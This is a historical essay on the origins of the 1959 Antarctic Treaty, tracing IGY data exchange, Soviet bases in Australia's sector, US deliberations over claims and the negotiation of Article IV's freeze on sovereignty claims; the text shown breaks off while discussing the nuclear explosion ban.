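On 25 August 1958 the Soviet observers at Vostok recorded a temperature of −87.4°C (−125.3°F), then the lowest ever measured on Earth. Rubin was at Mirny, the base that supplied Vostok, and may have heard about it almost at once. In October Tolstikov told the Americans at McMurdo that Vostok had recorded more than 120 degrees Fahrenheit below zero, about twenty degrees colder than the American low at the South Pole. Within eight months of the reading, the exact figure was in the American journal Monthly Weather Review, where *The Lowest Temperature in Antarctica* (April 1959) compared the records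 from Vostok, Sovetskaya and the South Pole. The Soviets had good reason to share the figure, because it was a record they could be proud of.

Most readings were less exciting, and the IGY had a formal procedure for sharing them. Observers at each station wrote up their measurements in a standard form, and their national committee collected them and sent copies to a World Data Centre. Centre A was in the United States, Centre B was in the Soviet Union, and Centre C consisted of institutes in western Europe, Japan and Australia. The centres were supposed to exchange copies so that each would have a full set. Soviet records went to Centre B, which had two sections. The Academy's Institute for Aeroclimatology handled eight disciplines, and its geomagnetic institute near Moscow handled five. The disciplines included meteorology, the earth's magnetism, the aurora, glaciers, oceans, earthquakes,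 and rockets and satellites.

Keeping several full sets of the data was safer than keeping one, since a fire or a war could destroy a single archive, and it let scientists consult the nearest set. The arrangement also suited two powers that did not trust each other, because each had an archive at home and did not have to rely on the other's staying open. Soviet scientists wanted open access too, and at the 1955 CSAGI assembly Belousov intervened to make sure the data would be available to all scientists.

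### Late, incomplete and missing data

The system worked unevenly. At the end of 1957, a third of the way through the IGY, Centre B was not yet operating, and eighteen Soviet stations in the Arctic still had no readings to send in some fields. But a survey for the American IGY committee in May 1959 found that the flow of Soviet data was above the world average in several fields. It also found that the data on auroras and glaciers were weak and that the situation with rockets and satellites was unsatisfactory.

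In 1960 Centre B listed everything it had sent out and received so far. Its responsibilities included rocket and satellite data, but it listed none sent or received. Both countries launched their satellites with rockets that came out of military programmes, so a full account of a flight might have helped one side judge the other's missiles. The two committees also argued about whether a station that recorded signals from another country's satellite had to hand over the original recording, and how soon. The Soviet committee needed such recordings more than the American one did, because it depended more on foreign stations, especially in the southern hemisphere. The CSAGI official Archibald Day went to Moscow in January 1958 to settle the rules for exchanging data, and a working group tried again that July. The committees never fully agreed, and the 1959 guide to the data centres reflected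 this.

Soviet officials also held back some ocean data by not labelling it as IGY data. In March 1958 eighteen men from various Soviet organisations met in Moscow to discuss oceanography. They wanted all Soviet ocean data to go to Centre B, but they worried that foreigners would then be entitled to see the "internal observations" that Soviet ships were collecting under the Five-Year Plan. They decided to store both kinds at the centre, handle them separately and send only the IGY data abroad. This broke no rule, because each country had promised to share only its IGY observations. Foreign scientists could check whether the promised data had arrived, but they had no way of knowing what else the Soviets had measured.

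Western countries fell short too. Sending data to Moscow as well as to a Western centre was optional, and few committees outside the Soviet bloc did it. A later Soviet report found that in many categories the data for 1957–59 had come from fewer than half of the committees in the IGY. Mistrust may explain some of this, but much of it was probably due to the effort of making another copy for an archive that the committees did not expect to use.

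The data were missing for several reasons. Secrecy most likely explains the missing satellite data and seems to be why the ocean data were kept separate, but glaciers and auroras were hardly sensitive subjects. The Soviet expeditions to the interior had run late, which may explain some of the weakness in glaciology. A government that found data missing from the archive could not easily tell whether its rival was hiding something or was behind schedule.

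### Stations and claims

A station could serve both science and a territorial claim, and countries sometimes chose its site to support the claim. Howkins cites Port Lockroy, a British base on the Peninsula. Local winds there obscured the larger weather pattern, so its readings were of little use to forecasters, and the British closed it for a time in the early 1950s. It was open again by the IGY. Howkins argues that during the IGY countries continued to build bases for political reasons and do useful science in them. In his account, governments funded much of the research because they were rivals, and he presents this as a correction to histories that credit cooperation for the advance of science.

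New Zealand's work around Hallett shows how closely the two purposes could fit together. In December 1957 the US Navy flew an eight-man party from the New Zealand Geological Survey to the station. They spent seven and a half weeks surveying glaciers and mountains, named two peaks, and went home on an American icebreaker with material for a map of about 100 miles of coast. The New Zealand Antarctic Society (1958) reported that the season's expeditions had covered 80,000 square miles, under a headline about explorers examining "the Ross Dependency", New Zealand's name for its sector.

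The gentlemen's agreement may not have helped here, because it covered only IGY work and the IGY's programme did not include geology or mapmaking, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Around the world in 365 days*. Countries did both from their IGY stations anyway. A claimant state could argue that a survey made from an IGY station was not IGY work and still counted as evidence of occupation.

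When the IGY ended, the United States handed Ellsworth station to Argentina in January 1959 and Wilkes station to Australia in February. This kept observations going at places where it no longer wanted to pay for them. But each station stood in the sector claimed by the country that received it, and Britain also claimed the sector around Ellsworth, at about 41°W. If the gentlemen's agreement had lapsed with the IGY, as Hayton argued, Argentina could now cite its occupation of Ellsworth as evidence against Britain's claim. Australia gained a third base on the mainland, in the same sector as the Soviet stations. It later replaced Wilkes with Casey, which it still runs.

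## Why did governments want a treaty when the IGY was ending?

The gentlemen's agreement would lapse with the IGY on 31 December 1958, but it did not require any country to leave Antarctica. By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases there, all in the sector that Australia claimed, and was preparing a sixth. Once the agreement lapsed, those bases might start to count towards a Soviet claim, and no treaty or court could settle the resulting dispute.

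### Australia's alarm

Richard Casey, Australia's minister for external affairs, had been worried since the Soviet Academy announced its expedition. In September 1955, two months after the Paris conference, he met American and New Zealand allies and told them that Soviet plans for regular flights to Antarctica were "most menacing". Shapley, in *Antarctic Treaty*, argues that the treaty was immediately prompted by Australia's fear that the Soviets would stay after the IGY and claim a sector.

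Australia first tried to deal with the problem by making sure the science stopped on time. In February 1957 it asked its diplomats to lobby other governments against extending the IGY and against setting up an international scientific body to succeed it. In the cable, published in the National Archives of Australia's *International scientific cooperation in Antarctica* (1957), it warned that the Soviets would gain further chances to establish their interest in the region. The IGY had not yet begun, so Australia was not reacting to a bad experience of it. The government with the most Soviet stations on its claimed territory did not see more shared science as a way to reach a settlement.

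When John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, came to Australia in March 1957, Casey pressed him to act on the political situation that the end of the IGY would leave in Antarctica. Dulles (1957), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, told President Eisenhower that the US policy of making no claims and recognising none "is getting us nowhere". He feared that the Russians were developing a base from which they could one day threaten the southern hemisphere, and he passed on an Australian warning about submarines. He asked for a fresh review by the National Security Council (NSC), the senior officials who advised the president on foreign and military policy.

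There was little evidence of a military threat. The CIA and the other American intelligence agencies reported in February 1958 that they knew of no Soviet military activity in Antarctica. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to base submarines or test missiles there, and believed science was a major reason for the Soviet programme. But Casey and Dulles were worried about what might happen over the next twenty years, which a survey of the existing bases could not show.

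### Plans for the years after 1958

The intelligence agencies also expected the Soviets to stay. Soviet officials had said several times that they would keep at least some of their stations, and the agencies judged that Moscow wanted a position equal to any other country's.

The Soviet leadership was less united than this suggests. Gan (2009), in *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year*, contrasts the political view of Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, with the scientific view of Mikhail Somov, deputy director of the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute. As the IGY ended, the government reconsidered its policy in light of the new proposals for international collaboration and tried to cut back its Antarctic research. Somov softened the cuts. He and the politicians could agree on the value of national prestige, even where they disagreed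 about the research.

American officials were also considering cuts. At an NSC meeting in June 1957, Eisenhower said that the United States would probably need no permanent stations in Antarctica after the IGY. But in November 1958, the CIA studied whether the American programme was adequate in view of a projected Soviet expansion (*Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position*, 1958). Both governments had reasons to spend less, but each would have found it hard to withdraw while the other stayed. An agreement that prevented stations from strengthening claims would make it safer for either government to close a station.

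According to Reynolds, scientists established the Special Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR) in February 1958 to continue international cooperation after the IGY. Australia had lobbied against this kind of body a year earlier. SCAR could coordinate research but could not decide whether a station built for that research supported a territorial claim, so its founding made the legal question more pressing. This does not seem to be what persuaded Washington, since the minutes of the NSC meeting that settled American policy a month later do not show anyone mentioning SCAR.

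India, which had neither a claim nor a station in Antarctica, added to the pressure in 1956 by proposing "The Question of Antarctica" for the agenda of the United Nations General Assembly. It later withdrew the proposal. According to State Department papers that Boggs circulated in May 1957, India feared the continent would become an area of East–West tension and possibly a site for nuclear tests.

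American officials expected India to try again, and they did not want the subject to reach the General Assembly, where most members had no claim in Antarctica. The intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could win support in Asia and Africa by arguing that the claimants were discriminating against everyone else. They also warned that the Soviets might take the matter to the UN themselves, especially if they learned that Western governments were discussing Antarctica without them. India raised the item again in July 1958 and again let it drop. The prospect of a UN debate gave governments already active in Antarctica a reason to reach an agreement among themselves first.

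### Washington plans a claim

Key documents released later show that the United States planned to claim territory in Antarctica until a few months before it proposed the treaty. The American side is unusually well documented. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014) suggests that officials may have spoken more frankly in meetings because the subject did not seem urgent, and that the government may have released the documents for the same reason.

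Eisenhower was sceptical of a territorial claim from the start. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that he asked Alan Waterman, head of the National Science Foundation, what the country would get for the expense. Waterman replied that weather data would be valuable but very little was known about minerals. Eisenhower compared a claim to a horse he would have to feed, and wanted to know its use before paying for it. He decided that the United States should reserve its rights, do what the scientists needed for the IGY, and ask friendly governments about a condominium, or shared sovereignty. The revised policy sought freedom of research for "free world nationals", though the first Soviet expedition was by then reaching the continent.

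After Dulles's telegram, officials drafted a much more ambitious policy. According to the draft that Boggs sent to the NSC's planners in May 1957, the United States now had to decide only when to make a claim. The draft set a provisional date of 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended. The United States would claim the two unclaimed areas and reserve its rights elsewhere. With the seven existing claims, the United States and its allies would then have claimed the whole continent. One objective was to "exclude our most probable enemies".

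The planners still wanted the United States to make a claim, but they wanted to wait because of the IGY. They reported that scientists and intelligence officials generally agreed an early claim might jeopardise the "highly satisfactory cooperation" in Antarctica, including with the Soviet Union. The United States would make its claim sooner only if the Soviets made one or the UN seemed about to act.

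The NSC adopted this approach on 26 June 1957, five days before the IGY opened. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that the United States would announce its full claim, after another review, once the IGY was no longer a major consideration. Several of those present were already worried about the cost. Dulles thought the country had a good enough basis for its claims and so didn't need to pay for more research than it wanted. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about the cost to his department.

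| NSC paper | Adopted | Policy on an American claim | Policy on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC 5424/1 | July 1954, amended January 1956 | Reserve all rights but make no claim for now | Seek an agreement with the "free world" claimants |
| NSC 5715/1 | June 1957 | Announce a full claim when the IGY is no longer a major consideration | Discuss an international regime with the claimants |
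| NSC 5804/1 | March 1958 | Make no immediate claim | Seek a joint administration that includes the Soviet Union |

### Should the Soviet Union be in or out?

In September 1957 Dulles brought in Paul Daniels, an experienced ambassador, to advise the State Department on Antarctica. Reynolds says Daniels wrote his own instructions, had Dulles approve them, and then began carrying them out.

Daniels began with secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand in October, when the American plan was still a condominium, or joint sovereignty. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Office of the Legal Adviser, Department of State* (1957) listed questions for the meeting, including whether the members would merge their claims and each hold an equal share of the whole area, whether each would run its own part or a commission would run everything, and whether one state could veto a decision.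 Argentina and Chile had rejected a similar scheme in 1948, and no answer to these questions was likely to please them.

Daniels and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, discussed the problem on 10 January 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Daniels asked whether the Soviet Union would be easier to control inside an international regime or outside it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, was more concerned that McMurdo, the main American supply base, stood in New Zealand's sector. He feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot" and suggested that it join Australia and New Zealand in asserting sovereignty over the areas they claimed.

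They met again two weeks later, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) gives the fullest account of Daniels's case. He argued that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever the United States did. Including them in the new arrangement would give other countries a way to observe what they were doing, he said, while leaving them out would probably lead them to redouble their efforts. New Zealand's government had also advised that a conference could succeed only if the Soviets came.

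Daniels said that a very broad claim would cause needless trouble with friendly countries, and that making any claim during the IGY would bring politics into the IGY and might lead to a debate in the General Assembly. He proposed instead that the United States reaffirm all its rights, make no claim, and invite the interested governments to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would still have restated its rights.

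The Chiefs were not convinced. Burke said that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. He wanted the United States to claim every area to which it had any legitimate title, even if it never pressed some of those claims. General Thomas White of the air force suggested applying the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing American policy against foreign intervention in the Americas, to Antarctica. Daniels pointed out that much of the continent was in the Eastern Hemisphere. When Daniels added that American scientists generally favoured an international arrangement, Burke replied that scientists usually did and that this was not always for the best.

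The intelligence agencies' estimate of 11 February supported Daniels on how an American claim would affect Soviet attendance at a conference. The agencies expected that if the United States claimed territory first, the Soviets would probably refuse to come, since attending might look like acceptance of the claim. If the United States made no claim and proposed to keep the continent free of military activity, the Soviets would probably attend. They would insist on a status equal to that of the seven claimants, and would ignore any regime set up without them. The United States therefore probably could not make its claim and still have a good chance of bringing the Soviets into a treaty.

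The NSC decided the matter on 6 March 1958. The minutes (National Security Council, 1958) show that when the review began, Dulles had agreed with the Chiefs that the United States should keep the Soviets out and claim a wide area. He changed his mind because most other countries would not support exclusion and he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force. He also expected a large American claim to provoke rival claims at once. He now thought that an agreement to demilitarise the whole continent would satisfy the legitimate American objectives.

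Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, repeated that negotiations with the Russians had gone badly before. He added that the Soviets would win the propaganda battle and might propose joint administration for other parts of the world. Eisenhower told Burke he had not dealt with Dulles's point that if the Soviets had a base and stayed, only force could remove them. Burke answered that he doubted bases in Antarctica were practicable. This was a fair reply to the fear of a Soviet base, but it also weakened the military case for keeping the Soviets out.

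Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, sided mostly with Dulles. He said that everyone would like to exclude the Soviets but agreed that it could not be done. He thought the State Department's procedure was excellent, but he doubted that Moscow would accept the terms, and if it refused, the Chiefs had little to fear. He also warned against any agreement that the United States could not enforce. Eisenhower expected inspection to be a very tough problem.

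The Council adopted the State Department's policy with one amendment, suggested by Dulles, that allowed the United States to leave part of Antarctica out of the joint administration. Dulles had in mind the disputed tip of the Peninsula. The president approved the amended policy as NSC 5804/1.

Dulles changed his position because the Soviets were already in Antarctica and would not leave. The IGY mattered to the decision mainly because Soviet scientists had used it to establish themselves there, with the other countries' consent. Its findings played almost no part in this discussion.

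### The note of 2 May 1958

Daniels drafted most of the note that the United States sent to the other eleven countries on 2 May 1958. The note presented the proposal very differently from how it had been discussed in March. He opened by praising the IGY as a "splendid example" of international cooperation and described the practical and theoretical value of the research. He wrote that the IGY would end that December, but the need for coordinated research in Antarctica would continue for many years, so the countries taking part should agree on how to continue it. He added that such an agreement would also prevent political rivalry and save them the expense of defending their separate interests.

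He proposed a treaty with two main aims: freedom of scientific investigation throughout Antarctica, and the use of the continent for peaceful purposes only. No country would have to renounce its historic rights or claims, but nobody would gain new rights or make new claims while the treaty lasted. Daniels wrote that the legal status quo would be "frozen". The idea resembled the gentlemen's agreement, but it would legally bind governments and cover more than IGY work.

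The freeze also had an older diplomatic source, the Escudero proposal. Under this 1948 Chilean plan, governments would have suspended the claims and allowed one another to do research. Reynolds, who told this history with Daniels present, saw the beginnings of the later solution in the Chilean plan. Daniels could therefore have arrived at a freeze without the IGY's example, though the IGY had since shown that twelve countries could work under one.

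In the note, Daniels also reserved all American rights in Antarctica, including the right to claim territory later. Reynolds calls this the strongest assertion of American rights for many years. The United States did not make the claim the Joint Chiefs wanted, but the note formally kept that option open.

The next day, Eisenhower announced the invitation in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958). He said that he knew of no more successful example of international cooperation, and that the treaty would continue it after 31 December. He also said that the United States had chosen the countries because each had done scientific work in Antarctica for the IGY.

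Basing invitations on IGY work let the United States include the Soviet Union without conceding any Soviet right to territory. The United States had spent ten years discussing Antarctica with the seven claimants, and any list based on claims would have excluded the Soviet Union. The IGY rule also brought in Belgium, Japan and South Africa, and gave Washington a neutral reason for not inviting India.

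### Sixty meetings in Washington

Gan dates the Soviet acceptance to 2 June 1958. Representatives of the twelve governments then met privately in Washington to prepare for a conference. Reynolds counts sixty meetings before the conference opened. They were frequent at first. A list of South African papers at Stellenbosch University includes summaries of eleven meetings between 8 July and 27 August. Beck (1985), in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*, used the papers of the American admiral George Dufek to study the first 26 meetings, and found the origins of the draft treaty in them. Reynolds adds that the talks were often tedious, and that delegates often lacked the instructions they needed from home to compromise.

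The Soviet delegation was the hardest to satisfy. It wanted to open the conference to any interested country, which would have lost the advantage of keeping the group small and experienced in Antarctica. It also opposed the draft article on territorial claims. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* reports that the other eleven countries appeared to accept this article, but the Soviets wanted to deal with claims separately, perhaps at a later conference. That would have removed the treaty's main protection for the claimants. Soviet scientists could have kept working in Australia's sector, and nothing would have stopped their government from citing their stations in a future claim.

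Casey himself raised the article on claims in early 1959, when he spoke privately to Nikolai Firubin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister who was attending a conference at Broadbeach in Queensland. They mainly discussed reopening their countries' embassies, which had been closed since a spy scandal in 1954. Casey followed up on the article with a letter.

The first sign of a change in Washington came on 28 April 1959, when Yuri Filippov of the Soviet Embassy called on Daniels. On 11 May the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch. In Daniels's own account, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), Menshikov said there had apparently been a misunderstanding about the article on claims. Daniels agreed, and thought the Russians were impressed by how similar the two countries' positions were. Neither country recognised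 any claim and both reserved their own rights, so a clause that left every position as it was would protect both.

Casey's appeal and Daniels's explanations may both have helped, and the timing fits either, but neither the Australian account nor Daniels's memorandum shows how officials in Moscow reached their decision. Another possible reason is that the Soviet government was already trying to spend less in Antarctica, which a freeze would let it do without giving up its position.

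Inspection caused less trouble than Eisenhower had feared. Daniels and Filippov had agreed in April that they might drop any limit on the number of observers each country could send, and Menshikov told Daniels that he foresaw no major difficulty. On 13 May, at their 46th meeting, the twelve governments agreed to hold the conference as early as possible in October. After two more talks with the Soviets that week, Daniels concluded that the two sides still disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty later and how to settle disputes under it.

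The claimants had to accept a treaty that would leave foreign stations on land they called their own. Casey defended this publicly in Wellington in August 1958. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Antarctica's Future*, he described a simple treaty that would create "free trade" in science, keep the continent free of military activity, and freeze all political claims, including those of Australia and New Zealand. In February 1957, Australia had tried to prevent cooperation from continuing at all. But it could not remove the Soviets, and a freeze would at least stop them from using their stations to build a legal case against it. Demilitarisation also addressed Australia's fear of a submarine base.

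Argentina and Chile were a different problem, because the rival they worried about most was Britain. Dulles had predicted that they would be the hardest to persuade. The freeze gave them what they had asked for in Paris in 1955, an assurance that cooperation would not affect sovereignty. The Americans also gradually gave up the idea of governing the continent jointly. In March 1958, the NSC still wanted a joint organisation to administer Antarctica. Two months later, Daniels mentioned only whatever joint arrangements might prove necessary. By October 1959, the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* called for only regular meetings at which the parties could recommend further measures. Argentina and Chile had refused joint rule in 1948, so dropping it probably made the treaty much easier for them to accept.

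According to the same position paper, the United States considered the signatures of the seven claimants and the Soviet Union essential. Two years after officials had drafted a policy to exclude the Soviets, the American delegation had instructions not to sign a treaty without them.

When the conference opened on 15 October 1959, the IGY had been over for more than nine months and the Soviets had not left Antarctica. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that three of their four active bases were in the sector Australia claimed, and that the American and Soviet delegates thoroughly agreed on the treaty's aims. Not every claimant was ready to sign. France had circulated its own paper on freezing claims in July 1958, and before the conference's first weekend the State Department learned that Paris had sent its delegation new instructions on the treaty's article on freezing claims.

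## How did the treaty freeze the claims, and what did it take from the IGY?

On 16 October 1959, the second day of the conference, the French delegation, under new instructions, told the Americans and Australians that Paris wanted to leave out one clause of Article IV, the article on territorial claims. Under this clause, a state would not recognise anyone else's claim merely by signing the treaty. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, told the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* (1959) that the Americans had called the clause essential to any treaty. His delegation got the French to take the matter up with Paris again.

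Article IV had to be acceptable to the seven governments that claimed parts of Antarctica, the two that wanted to keep the option of claiming some, and Belgium, Japan and South Africa, which claimed nothing.

### Article IV, clause by clause

The final text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 preserves the legal position each state had when it joined. Paragraph 2 limits what a state can gain from anything it does afterwards.

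| Clause | Effect | Who needed it most |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Joining gives up no right or claim that a state has already asserted | The seven claimants |
| 1(b) | Joining neither gives up nor weakens any "basis of claim" a state may have | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| 1(c) | Joining does not change whether a state recognises another's right, claim or basis of claim | States that recognised no claim |
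| 2, first sentence | Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, or create sovereignty | Claimants with foreign stations in their sectors |
| 2, second sentence | No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force | Claimants who feared an American or Soviet claim |

Clause 1(a) let the claimants sign without having to tell their publics that they had given anything up. *La década de 1960 en la política antártica argentina* quotes a formal declaration in which Argentina cited the clause and said that nothing in the treaty affected its rights. The declaration based those rights on legal titles, acts of possession and geographical continuity.

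A "basis of claim", in clause 1(b), is anything a state might later cite to support a claim, such as a discovery, a landing or a station. The United States could cite its explorers' flights and expeditions. The Soviet Union could cite Bellingshausen's voyage, which its chief delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, brought up at the conference. *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic* points out that Bellingshausen's records mention no sighting of land identified as part of the continent, though Soviet geographers declared him its discoverer in 1949. Clause 1(b) preserved whatever basis a state might have without judging its strength, so the conference did not have to argue about what he had seen. Japan gained little from the clause because, as Hayton notes, it had renounced any Antarctic claim in its 1951 peace treaty.

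Clause 1(c) preserves each state's position on the "recognition or non-recognition" of other states' claims. The United States could keep rejecting all seven claims, and Britain could keep recognising Australia's while rejecting Argentina's. *El Tratado Antártico* (Mora Miranda, 2019), a 1961 lecture by the head of the Chilean delegation that was later republished in a journal, says that under the conference's first draft, signing did not amount to recognising another country's claim, but nothing protected the recognition that some claimants already gave one another. France may have feared that this one-sided wording would make its own claim look weaker.

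Mora recalls that the United States, the Soviet Union and the other non-claimants immediately opposed the French deletion. The Chileans drafted different wording and showed it to other delegations privately, because the French ambassador had asked them not to submit it formally. The conference then put off its decision until André Gros, the French foreign ministry's legal adviser, arrived in Washington. Gros told the delegates that law was not an end in itself and that they were there to record their governments' intentions accurately. All twelve delegations accepted the text he proposed.

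Mora says the new clause 1(c) was largely Chile's work. He was speaking at the University of Chile about his own delegation, so he had reason to emphasize its role, but the change in wording fits his account. The non-claimants kept the protection they had insisted on, and the claimants got equal protection for their recognition of one another's claims.

Paragraph 2 of Article IV removed a major reason for competing by building stations. Before the treaty, a claimant had to keep up some activity in its sector, or a rival could argue that its title was incomplete. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim. The word "denying" means that a government can close a station without weakening its legal case.

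The two powers gave up the most under the second sentence of the paragraph. In May 1958 the United States had reserved its right to claim territory. It now agreed not to use that right while the treaty was in force, and the treaty has no expiry date.

Governments can therefore describe Antarctica in opposite ways. Muntean, who writes on American Antarctic policy, says the United States championed a "sovereign-free region". Chile's delegation told the 1959 conference that its sector was part of the country's southernmost province. Both governments could join the treaty because Article IV did not require either to change its position.

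### A Soviet base in Australia's sector

Mirny, the main Soviet base, stood on a coast that Australia claimed. Once the gentlemen's agreement lapsed at the end of 1958, the Soviet government was free to cite its work there in support of a claim. It could have argued that its people, with bases on the coast and deep inland, occupied the area more effectively than Australia's did. To counter this, Australia would have had to protest, build more stations, or both.

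The gap lasted nearly thirty months because all twelve signatories had to ratify the treaty. Delegates had considered an interim agreement, but Chile objected that it would amount to a provisional treaty that the Chilean parliament had not ratified, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The conference recommended only that the governments meet in Washington two months after signing to discuss interim arrangements. Britain ratified first, in May 1960, and the Soviet Union followed in November. Argentina, Australia and Chile deposited their ratifications on 23 June 1961, and the treaty took effect that day.

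After the treaty took effect in June 1961, running Mirny station no longer strengthened the Soviet Union's case for claiming the coast. The Soviet Union could not make a claim while the treaty was in force, but it kept any basis for one that it already had from Bellingshausen's voyage or from its activity before that date. Australia kept its existing claim, but new Australian stations no longer strengthened it. If the treaty ended, the two governments would in principle resume the argument with the evidence they had in 1961.

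Australia also gained the right to send inspectors to Mirny without Soviet permission, but it could not exercise ordinary authority over everyone there. Under Article VIII, inspectors, exchanged scientists and the staff accompanying them answer only to the courts of their own country. The treaty does not settle who has jurisdiction over anyone else, such as a Soviet mechanic who commits a crime at Mirny. If two governments disagree about such a case, they must consult at once and look for a solution both can accept.

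### The Chilean plan of 1948

Julio Escudero, a professor who had been legal adviser to Chile's foreign ministry, described his plan for a freeze to the American official Caspar Green in Santiago in July 1948. According to an editors' note to a memorandum by Hulley (1949), he suggested that the interested countries jointly declare a freeze on their existing legal rights for five or ten years.

Chile made the proposal official that October, when it rejected the American plan for shared sovereignty. It suggested an agreement, lasting five years or more, in which the interested countries would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions south of a set parallel would not strengthen future claims. The Chilean foreign minister told the American ambassador that no Chilean government could abandon its claims without serious trouble with public opinion, and that he thought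 a settlement should wait until the world crises of the time were over (Bowers, 1948, *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*).

According to *Thirty-Seven Degrees Frigid* (2003), a study of US-Chilean relations, the United States accepted the Chilean plan to avoid further disputes among the claimants, who had rejected the American proposal. In January 1950 American officials gave the Chilean embassy a revised draft. They had removed whaling, which they wanted to leave to the international whaling convention. Hulley (1950), in *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge of British Commonwealth and Northern European*, noted that the British had already seen the draft informally and that officials should not tell the Chileans this.

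Chile had therefore combined a freeze on claims with an exchange of scientific data eighteen months before Berkner proposed a third Polar Year. Escudero was one of the three men who signed the treaty for Chile in 1959.

| | Chilean plan, 1948 | Gentlemen's agreement, 1955 | Article IV, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Nations with an interest in Antarctica | Countries doing IGY work there | Twelve signatories, and states that join later |
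| Legal force | Proposal only | None | Binding |
| Activities covered | New bases and expeditions | IGY work | All acts and activities |
| Duration | Five to ten years | Until the end of the IGY | No end date |

The talks on the Chilean plan had not included the Soviet Union. The gentlemen's agreement added eighteen months of experience with a freeze that included the Soviets.

### What came from the IGY

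The treaty borrows most clearly from the IGY in Article II, under which freedom of scientific investigation, and cooperation towards it, continue "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". The delegates chose these words to satisfy Argentina, though they may read like a tribute to the scientists.

The conference began with a simpler draft that provided for freedom of investigation, subject to the rest of the treaty. According to Mora Miranda, the Argentine delegation objected from the start because its government feared that other countries would use such a broad freedom to move into territory it considered Argentine. Six delegations proposed new wordings. On 21 October South Africa suggested tying the freedom to the way governments had applied it during the IGY. Most delegates liked this, but the Argentine and Soviet delegations had to consult their governments, and Argentina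 did not accept until 17 November. Mora writes that the issue threatened the conference.

Argentina presumably saw the reference to the IGY as a limit, because it tied foreign scientists' freedom to the IGY's terms, which had not affected sovereignty.

Leary and Jabour, in *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, find no substantive disagreement in the negotiating documents about whether science should have a central role. This is compatible with Mora's account. Nobody at the conference opposed research, but Argentina delayed the article for almost four weeks because it worried about who could do research in its sector and on what terms.

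Article III turned three IGY practices into treaty obligations. Governments must exchange their research plans, as they had at the CSAGI conferences. They must exchange scientists between stations, as the Americans and Soviets had at Little America and Mirny. They must exchange their results and make them freely available, which the World Data Centres had tried to arrange. But these duties apply only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a government that sent its data late or had no room for a visiting scientist would rarely be in clear breach.

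Chile proposed an Antarctic research institute, but the conference did not pursue the idea. SCAR, the scientists' own committee, continued to coordinate the research. In 1961, at their first meeting under the treaty, the governments acknowledged the importance of SCAR's recommendations. As in the IGY, a non-governmental body helped plan the research and governments paid for it.

The treaty also drew its twelve original signatories from the IGY. Article IX gives them a permanent right to attend the consultative meetings, where governments agree on further measures. A state that joins later has that right only while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Leary and Jabour describe science as a condition for a role in governing the continent.

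The twelve did not have to meet this test. South Africa got a permanent vote, although its work before the conference had, according to Hayton, been limited to weather observations on islands north of Antarctica. Polish scientists began work in Antarctica in 1958–59 with Soviet help, and the Soviet Union planned to hand over its Oasis station to them. Poland asked to attend the conference but did not get a seat. It joined in June 1961, two weeks before the treaty took effect, and did not get a vote until 1977.

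The research test gave governments a new political reason to do science. Before 1957, Britain, Argentina and Chile had run stations partly to support their claims. After 1961, a country outside the original twelve could run one to get a vote. Either motive might lower the quality of the research, but many countries can have a vote, whereas only one can own a given piece of land.

### Demilitarisation

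During the IGY, no rule prevented a country from bringing weapons to Antarctica. The treaty's ban on military activity came from governments. The closest precedent was the statement on warships that Britain, Argentina and Chile had renewed each year since 1949, but it covered only naval movements.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Peaceful use was the first item on the State Department's list of conditions for signing. Mora credits the Soviet delegation with extending the draft to cover all military activity and all weapons tests.

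The same article allows governments to use military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. The United States needed this exception because its navy supplied its stations, and Chile had asked for it too. On 30 November, Chile also declared in the conference minutes that its regular armed forces could maintain its present and future bases, and that the article did not reduce its right of self-defence. Soldiers may therefore run a base if its purpose is peaceful, and an outsider cannot always judge that purpose by seeing who runs the base.

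### The ban on nuclear explosions

The delegations already agreed to ban nuclear weapons tests. Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised the others by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion, including those for research or engineering. Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*, by the historian Ryan Musto, calls this the greatest challenge of the conference. Argentina argued that radioactive fallout was dangerous. The United States objected that peaceful explosions might one day be useful in Antarctica. American officials also suspected that Argentine diplomats who sided with the political opposition wanted to embarrass their president, Arturo Frondizi, before an election.

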